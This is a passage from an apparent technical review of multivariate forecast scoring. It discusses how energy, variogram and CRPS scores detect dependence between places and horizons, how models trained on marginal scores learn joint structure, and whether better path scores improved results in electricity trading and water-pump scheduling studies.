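The energy score improves by less than 3%, while the CRPS of the maximum improves by a quarter. The smaller improvement is still detectable, since the 95% interval for the effect of linking horizons excluded zero even with ten paths.

Linking horizons improved the variogram score between horizons on all 14 datasets, but linking variables helped on only 11. Using the same high value of ρ for every series gave much of the improvement that came from estimating ρ. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the tendency of high values to follow high values. Choi and colleagues do not claim that better scores led to better decisions.

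### Shuffling places and variables

Two studies from 2026 ran similar experiments on weather and ocean forecasts, but neither tested dependence between horizons. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, two to twelve weeks ahead. They compared its 500-member ensembles with random draws from past years. At every lead time, the model had a better CRPS than the historical draws but a worse variogram score. They then shuffled the ensemble values separately at each gauge, which breaks the dependence between gauges. This changed the energy score only slightly but changed the variogram score a lot.

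The variogram result does point to a fault, since a perfect forecast can't score worse on average than draws from past years. The pair with by far the largest deficit was Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98.

Howard and Barnes also infer that learned models have a structural problem with joint distributions, but their evidence for this is less convincing, because perfect forecasts show the same gap. In a simplified simulation of the atmosphere, their model's skill was higher on the CRPS than on the variogram score with every amount of training data, from 0.7 to 170 equivalent years. If two places are independent and normal, and a perfect forecast explains 19% of the variance at each, its CRPS is 10% better than that of historical draws. Its variogram score (with p = 0.5) is only 2.5% better, because knowing a little about each place reveals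 very little about the size of the difference between them. When a perfect forecast's CRPS is 50% better, its variogram score is about 45% better.

Howard and Barnes's comparison with a physical model is more informative. At one lead time, the ratio of variogram skill to CRPS skill was 0.91 for the physical ensemble and 0.75 for the diffusion model. However, they matched the two ensembles in spread but not in accuracy, and this ratio rises with accuracy.

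Yi and Seo changed the correlations between five weather variables at the same station and time and left the marginals fixed. Their model forecasts a joint normal distribution. Setting these correlations to zero worsened the joint logarithmic score by 2.3 to 4.6 per station, and using a fixed correlation matrix estimated from past data worsened it by 0.4 to 1.5. The fixed matrix also worsened the CRPS of the difference between two pressure measurements by 11% to 25%.

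But the learned correlations did not help forecast a rare combination of heat and dryness, which occurs about 0.5% of the time. Replacing them changed the Brier score for this event by between −4.2% and +0.7%, and the replacements were slightly better from six hours ahead onwards. One possible reason is that a normal distribution uses the same correlation for ordinary and extreme weather, and the typical correlation may be wrong for extremes. A better joint score therefore does not guarantee better probabilities for a particular event.

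### Training on marginal scores

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes FGN, a global weather model from Google DeepMind that learned joint structure between places even though its training minimised the CRPS at each place separately. This seems to contradict the expectation that a model trained only on marginal scores, which can't distinguish between pairings, would learn nothing about dependence. FGN's marginal forecasts also had a better CRPS than those of its predecessor, GenCast, on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, level and lead time, with an average improvement of 6.5%.

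The dependence has to come from the architecture, the way the network turns random noise into forecasts. A small model of the normal example shows how. Let the two horizons be

x_1 = z_1 and x_2 = a z_1 + b z_2,

where z_1 and z_2 are independent standard normal draws and training adjusts a and b. The correlation is a/√(a² + b²). The expected CRPS at horizon 2 depends only on the variance a² + b², so training moves a and b by the same proportion until their squares add up to 1. The ratio between them never changes on average, and neither does the correlation:

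| Starting values of a and b | Correlation before training | Correlation after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Both models end up with perfect marginals, but neither learns the true correlation of 0.8. If the network could use only z_1, x_2 could only be z_1 or −z_1, so the horizons would be perfectly correlated or perfectly anticorrelated. If each horizon could use only its own noise, the horizons would be independent.

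A large network is more constrained than this. One draw of noise affects the forecast at every place, and the same weights have to give correct marginals for many places, variables and weather situations. Few ways of using the noise do this, and those that do may tend to move neighbouring places together, as real weather does. This would explain how FGN can learn joint structure from marginal scores, but the CRPS does not guarantee it, so anyone training a model this way has to check the dependence between its outputs separately.

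PathFM first learns from complete observed futures, so it doesn't rely on its architecture alone. Training adds the fair CRPS only in the last stage, while the faster version of the model continues to imitate the original. In a matched test of 2,000 further training steps, adding the CRPS gave a path score of 0.525, compared with 0.519 for imitation alone. Training on a marginal score can improve path scores because they also depend on how good the marginals are.

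Yao and colleagues then added the energy score to this last stage. The path score went from 0.5252 to 0.5253, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.0008 to 0.0008. This doesn't show that joint scores are useless for training, because the model had already learned its dependence by then, the test was short, and the energy score gives little weight to dependence. Chen and colleagues instead trained a model of electricity prices on the energy score from the start. Its paths had better Dawid-Sebastiani scores than those of two statistical methods that add dependence in a separate step.

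### Path scores and profits in electricity trading

Chen and colleagues also tested whether forecasts with better scores earned more money. In their test, a producer has one megawatt-hour to sell for each hour of the day on the German intraday market. It chooses in advance one of ten short selling windows between three hours and 30 minutes before delivery. The trading rule finds the window with the highest price on each simulated path, then picks the window that comes up most often. They applied the rule over 200 days in 2019 and scaled profits from 0, for always selling in the worst window, to 100, for always selling in the best.

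The table gives the scores for daytime hours, where lower is better, and the profits for all hours.

| Method | Energy score | Dawid-Sebastiani score | Variogram score, p = 0.5 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on the energy score | 10.30 | 34.76 | 0.70 | 52.3 |
| Point forecast plus resampled past error paths | 10.18 | 38.43 | 0.70 | 51.8 |
| Quantiles plus Gaussian copula | 10.86 | 45.10 | 0.83 | Below 50.3 |
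| Always sell in the last window | – | – | – | 50.3 |

The forecast that did worst on every score also earned the least of the three, less than a rule that needs no forecast. The other two methods are nearly tied. Resampling has the better energy score, while the neural network has the better Dawid-Sebastiani score and the higher profit. The profits differ by half a point on the scale, which is too little to settle which score is the better guide. A second version of the network, which Chen and colleagues trained partly to predict the best window, earned slightly less under this rule.

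The decision also makes this a weak test of dependence. If the producer must choose a window in advance, its expected income is the mean price in that window, which depends only on the marginals. The trading rule does use the paths, but it can choose the wrong window. Suppose one window always pays €50, while another pays €51 on 60% of paths and €40 on the rest. The rule chooses the second window, which pays only €46.60 on average. Dependence would matter to a producer who could watch the price and decide at each window whether to sell or wait, because the current price would help predict later ones.

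### Path scores and pump control

Pumping water into a storage tank is a better test, because the tank's level depends on the running total of demand. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (Kley-Holsteg, 2026) simulates a German water supplier that chooses its pumps and buys its electricity over 36 hours. It starts the simulation from 100 random points in 2025, using three forecasting systems. Each system produced 1,000 paths of water demand and electricity prices, and an algorithm reduced these to five paths for the scheduling software.

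Two of the systems use regression models and the third is naive. The table shows their scores for water demand, computed from the five paths:

| Forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First regression model | 327 | 2,524 | 582 |
| Second regression model | 333 | 2,561 | 577 |
| Naive | 546 | 3,992 | 748 |

The ranking of the pump schedules largely matched the ranking of the forecasts. The best schedule saved about 9%, or roughly €236,000 a year, compared with an operator who ignores changes in the electricity price. But the regression models beat the naive forecast on the marginal scores as well as the path scores, so the savings could come from better marginals alone.

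Kley-Holsteg also compared schedules based on the five paths with schedules based on a single forecast. The costs were similar, but the single-forecast schedules deviated much more from the electricity bought in advance and broke the limits on the tank and pumps sooner. The comparison isn't exact, because the software planned the single-forecast schedules for all 36 hours at once and the others in overlapping blocks of 12 hours.

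Reducing the ensemble to five paths exposed another mismatch between scores and decisions. The algorithm chooses the five that best match the full ensemble by energy distance, the quantity behind the energy score. This gives a good overall match but doesn't prioritize the tails of the forecast, and randomly chosen paths were surprisingly competitive at preserving them. The tails matter most here because the tank runs low when demand is unusually high.

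Neither study re-paired the paths and reran the decisions, which would show how much of the benefit comes from dependence. The closest test is the simulation of solar plants in the previous section, where the operator lost 2.3% of its profit to broken correlations.
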